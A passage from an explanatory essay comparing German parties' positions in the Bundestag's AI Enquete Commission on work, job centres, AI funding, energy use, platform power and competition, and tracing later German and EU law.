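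The directive is stricter about algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work. A platform may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, and a human must decide whether to suspend or close an account. These rules protect self-employed couriers as well as employees, but not a warehouse worker at an ordinary company, whose scanner may record just as much. EU law now gives some self-employed people more specific protection against monitoring than many employees have.

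### Training and job centres

ver.di wanted a legal right to lifelong training and state support for people who reduce their hours to learn. The majority supported training in general and a stronger role for works councils in it, but neither of these entitlements. The SPD, the Greens and the FDP later planned a paid period of education leave, then dropped it from their training law of 2023. They did create a new benefit that replaces 60 percent of lost net pay, or 67 percent for parents, while employees train for another job in the same company. It is available only if structural change threatens a substantial share of the workforce and the company has an agreement with its works council or a union. An employee who simply wants to learn about AI has no claim to it.

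The project group also looked at job centres and other offices that handle employment and benefits. The best-known case was in Austria, where the public employment service planned to sort jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work. The data protection authority stopped the plan in August 2020. Critics feared that people with poor scores would get less help, although they might need it most.

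The group did not rule out such systems but proposed a framework for identifying critical applications and testing them properly. The AI Act's high-risk rules now partly do this for decisions on benefits. The group also wanted offices to use the time AI saves for understaffed departments, advice and job placement, and to put better service ahead of replacing staff. The AI Act does not require this, so job centres would have to argue for keeping those staff each time the government draws up a budget.

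## How did they differ on ecological costs and platform power?

The majority text on energy and platforms was fairly close to what Die Linke and the Greens wanted, and the CDU/CSU dissented from parts of it. Die Linke and the Greens disagreed mainly about the purpose of AI policy. Die Linke rejected the race with the USA and China, while the Greens wanted Europe to compete by its own rules.

### What the state should pay for

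Most members of the project group on the economy wanted the state to spend much more on AI. In the summary of their provisional results, which the Bundestag published in December 2019, they gave priority to start-ups, applied research, smaller companies and computing infrastructure. They hoped Germany and Europe could then compete with the USA and China. They knew that Germany's planned €3 billion by 2025 was already more than France or Britain intended to spend, but thought it modest next to the €12.8 billion they cited for the Chinese city of Tianjin alone, a figure from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to the CDU.

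Sitte later complained that Die Linke had repeatedly had to push for the common good, so the unnamed minority that wanted public money only for AI that served the common good probably included Tatti and Butollo, the party's representatives in the group. Both also signed Die Linke's dissenting opinion on business and work, which concerns the executive summary's chapter with the recommendations on start-ups and business funding.

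By the final report, the majority had moved towards the minority without adopting its rule. In the extracts that Schröder and Röspel compiled, the members called for public funding for applications that could help society but would struggle on the market. They also wanted the state to fund fields that promised either social benefits or lasting economic value, whereas the minority would presumably have accepted only social benefits as a criterion. The group on the state, which Domscheit-Berg chaired, also proposed a social innovation fund for common-good AI in areas such as education, the environment and consumer protection.

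Almost any party could claim to favour the common good. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2019) covers a motion in which the AfD promised, in the title, to develop AI both for Germany as a place of innovation and for the good of society. A rule that gives money only to AI for the common good needs a stricter definition of the term. It is also hard to apply to basic research, because the same method for recognising objects in images can help sort waste or help a shop track its customers. The rule would work better for applied projects, where applicants can say what they intend to build and for whom.

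The economy group also disagreed about whether AI systems are value-neutral, an "empty shell" that people can use for good or bad purposes. If they are, the state can fund the technology broadly and regulate its uses. If a system already contains values, funders should also examine its design. The members noted that studies supported both views. In the final report's economy chapter, they wrote that people can develop and use a technology with good or bad intentions, but in the ethics chapter they wrote that developers, especially those who train learning systems, always build their values into the technology.

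The ethics chapter describes finished systems better. If one company trains a news feed to maximise clicks and another trains the same algorithm to offer varied opinions, readers will see different articles, even though nobody has misused either system. The "empty shell" more plausibly describes the algorithm before training.

One could agree with Die Linke that AI is not neutral and still want to compete with the USA and China. In the ethics chapter, the members used this view to argue for developing AI in Germany and Europe, because otherwise people elsewhere would decide which values it contained.

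### The energy AI uses and the energy it saves

The report's chapter on ecological sustainability opens with a claim from a technology magazine that training a very large neural network once could cause more than 300 tonnes of CO2, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car. In 2021, researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, recalculated the estimate behind this figure as about 3 tonnes. The original estimate was for an automated search through many network designs, and it assumed less efficient hardware and far more computation than Google had used. Google has an interest in low figures, but the size of the correction shows how little outsiders knew about AI's energy use in 2020.

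The commission also reported that running the computers in a self-driving car took about 2,500 watts, or 10 to 20 percent of the energy for driving. Its members listed ways AI might save resources elsewhere, such as by smoothing traffic, better integrating renewable power into the grid, and recovering more recycled material from waste.

These savings can disappear through the rebound effect, in which people use a service more because efficiency has made it cheaper or more convenient. The majority of the mobility group wanted policymakers to counter this, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020). For example, suppose a car needs 100 units of energy a week, and the computers for self-driving raise this to 115. If better routing saves a fifth, the total falls to 92, below the original 100. If people then travel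 25 percent further because they can read or sleep on the way, the total returns to 115.

The majority recommended a "Sustainable AI" brand for applications that use little energy and save resources, provided that someone could define concrete criteria and enforce them. They also wanted the state to:

- promote energy-efficient AI systems and create incentives to save resources;
- support better use of waste heat from data centres;
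- fund research and a model university curriculum on sustainable programming;
- commission a study of how much CO2 AI could save in energy, industry, agriculture, housing and transport.

In the full chapter, the members asked for transparency about the electricity and resources that AI consumes over its whole life cycle, and for binding rules on sustainable production and the recovery of raw materials. The Bundestag's executive summary mentions only better data on energy use, which makes the commission seem more cautious than it was.

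The summary lists no dissenting opinion on its sustainability chapter from Die Linke, the Greens or anyone else. Unless members dissented from the full chapter, the commission was less divided on ecology than on data or work. The Greens had pressed for the chapter, so its inclusion was already a considerable success for them.

Both parties returned to the subject later. Die Linke called for "sustainable and socially just" regulation in the title of its 2023 motion on the draft AI Act (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales*, 2023). The Greens, by then in government, ran the economy ministry, which prepared the 2023 Energy Efficiency Act. As passed, the act required larger data centres to match half of their electricity with renewable power from 2024 and all of it from 2027. New data centres also had to reuse part of their waste heat.

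The EU's AI Act has partly met the demand for transparency. Since August 2025, most developers of general-purpose models have had to document how much energy their models consume, but they have to show this only to the authorities, and only on request, so the public may never see it.

Energy use is now a much larger question than it was for the commission. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, roughly as much as Germany. In November 2026 it projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and it attributed about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities.

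These figures measure only what data centres consume, not any savings elsewhere. They show that more efficient chips and models have not kept total consumption down. A rebound effect could explain this, but so could entirely new uses of AI, since many of today's uses hardly existed in 2020.

### Why rivals cannot catch up with data-rich companies

A search engine learns from what its users click on, so its results improve and attract more users, who provide more data. A rival may write equally good software and still fall behind because it has fewer users to learn from. The commission found that companies with little data could hardly challenge a data-rich one, and sometimes not at all, without access to its data. Learning systems increase this advantage because they need data for training.

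Smaller companies could respond by pooling their data, but the members found that such plans often failed because companies feared breaking competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The majority therefore wanted more legal certainty for data sharing and clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms. The economy group also discussed data trustees (neutral bodies that manage data for several parties) and a data-sharing obligation for some companies with public contracts. The mobility group suggested European rules of conduct to keep mobility platforms from becoming entrenched monopolies.

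Members disagreed more about personal data. In its 2019 summary, the economy group listed obstacles to collecting and processing such data among the problems that held back European AI. The SPD and the Greens answered in a footnote that they did not consider data protection an obstacle. The footnote doesn't mention Die Linke, but that is not evidence that Die Linke agreed with the majority.

Less than a year later, the commission recommended preserving the balance between data protection and innovation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It wanted to keep the regulation's basic principles and clarify uncertain rules through codes of conduct and certification. This time the CDU/CSU dissented from both the summary's chapter on data and the law chapter's recommendations. Eight of its members of parliament, including Kemmer, Sauer and Schön, signed the opinion with six of its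 experts.

The Greens' and the SPD's position had moved from a footnote to the majority text. The argument continued in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data.

### Media platforms and the digital tax

The project group on media examined companies such as search engines and social networks, which decide what people see even if they produce no content themselves. In a summary of provisional results that the Bundestag published in September 2020, the members explained that users provide their data in exchange for these services, and the platforms use it to sell advertising. Algorithmically personalised selection had become the most common way for people aged 18 to 24 to get news.

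The group said that changes to competition law and "possibly" a digital tax would be sensible ways to preserve media diversity. In the final report, the majority dropped the "possibly" and called a tax on the platforms' AI-based services a useful instrument. The CDU/CSU again dissented, so on this point the largest governing party lost and the result was closer to the left.

The signatures help explain how this happened. Four of the CDU/CSU's seven experts signed the dissenting opinion. The other three, Alexander Filipović, Tina Klüwer and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, had all sat in the media group. Filipović and Müller-Lietzkow had signed the party's opinion on data, so they were willing to dissent in general. They may not have voted for the tax, but the party evidently could not rely on its experts here. The executive summary lists no reply to either opinion.

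A digital tax would raise money without giving competitors any data, and platforms may pass it on. After France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019, Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by about the same percentage. Wolfram Weimer, the culture commissioner in Germany's CDU-led government, revived the idea in 2025 when he suggested a 10 percent levy on large platforms.

The majority was more hesitant about platforms' effects on public debate. It wanted legal limits on the personal data that parties and platforms may use for political microtargeting (showing tailored political advertising to selected people), and access to platform data for researchers, journalists and market regulators. But it considered further research the most urgent task, and the group thought the state should not regulate filter bubbles, in which people see only opinions they already hold, until researchers had established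 how large and harmful they were.

The Greens had asked for clear rules in their dissenting opinion on social media, so the difference was mainly in timing. The majority had good reason to wait because the evidence on filter bubbles was weak. But outsiders could not easily produce better evidence while the platforms controlled the data, so waiting also favoured the platforms. Die Linke's call for quick regulation mainly concerned the platform market.

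EU law has since moved closer to the Greens' position. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to public debate, give approved researchers access to data, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The media group had also suggested stricter treatment for recommendation systems above a certain number of users. Since October 2025, another EU law has allowed advertisers to target online political advertising only with data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU.

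### Competition or competitiveness

Germany adopted rules of conduct for dominant platforms within three months of the commission's report, although the government had begun preparing them before the report appeared. Since January 2021, section 19a of the competition act has let the Federal Cartel Office designate companies of "paramount significance" across markets. The office can then forbid them, for example, to favour their own services or to obstruct users who want to take their data elsewhere. By 2024 it had designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, the same five companies the commission had singled out for their large stocks of data.

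The EU's Digital Markets Act works differently, because its duties apply automatically once the European Commission has named a company a "gatekeeper". They took effect for the first gatekeepers in March 2024. Gatekeepers may not combine personal data from different services without consent, and Google must let rival search engines use some of its search data on fair terms. These two rules address the Enquete Commission's concern about data-rich companies more directly than a tax would. However, the Act does not list AI models or chatbots as a separate category, so it applies to them most easily when they are part of a service it already covers, such as a search engine.

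In 2025, the government asked a new expert commission, the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, about AI and competition. The title of its report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), includes both competition and competitiveness. These aims can conflict, since a government that wants a European champion may have to tolerate a dominant company at home.

According to heise online's *Commission Competition and AI*, the expert commission on AI and competition met five times and made 20 recommendations on how Germany could catch up in using AI. heise online expected wide agreement with the commission's call to promote German and European products, but disputes over the details. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Final meeting of the expert commission on AI and competition* reported that the co-chairs were Rupprecht Podszun, a law professor, and Rolf Schumann, the head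 of Schwarz Digits. Schwarz Digits sells cloud services in Germany, so it would benefit if the state favoured European suppliers.

In Die Linke's March 2026 motion, Lemke and colleagues started from a different premise, that AI was no cure-all for society's problems, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The motion failed in committee. Its argument was hardly radical, because the majority in 2020 had also written that AI was just a tool and that politicians still had to find political solutions.

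The Greens submitted a motion in July 2026 on making Europe an AI location. The phrase is close to the *Standortlogik* that Die Linke had criticised in 2020, but the aim was not new for the Greens. In a motion from the commission's first months, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2018) warned that Germany risked falling behind in AI. The party rejected a "blind race" with the USA or China and wanted to pool national efforts in an independent European approach that respected social justice and civil liberties. It also said that a consistent legal framework was a precondition for using AI and would not hold it back.

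The EU has since adopted much of the framework the Greens asked for in 2018, and the Greens now urge the government to implement it faster.
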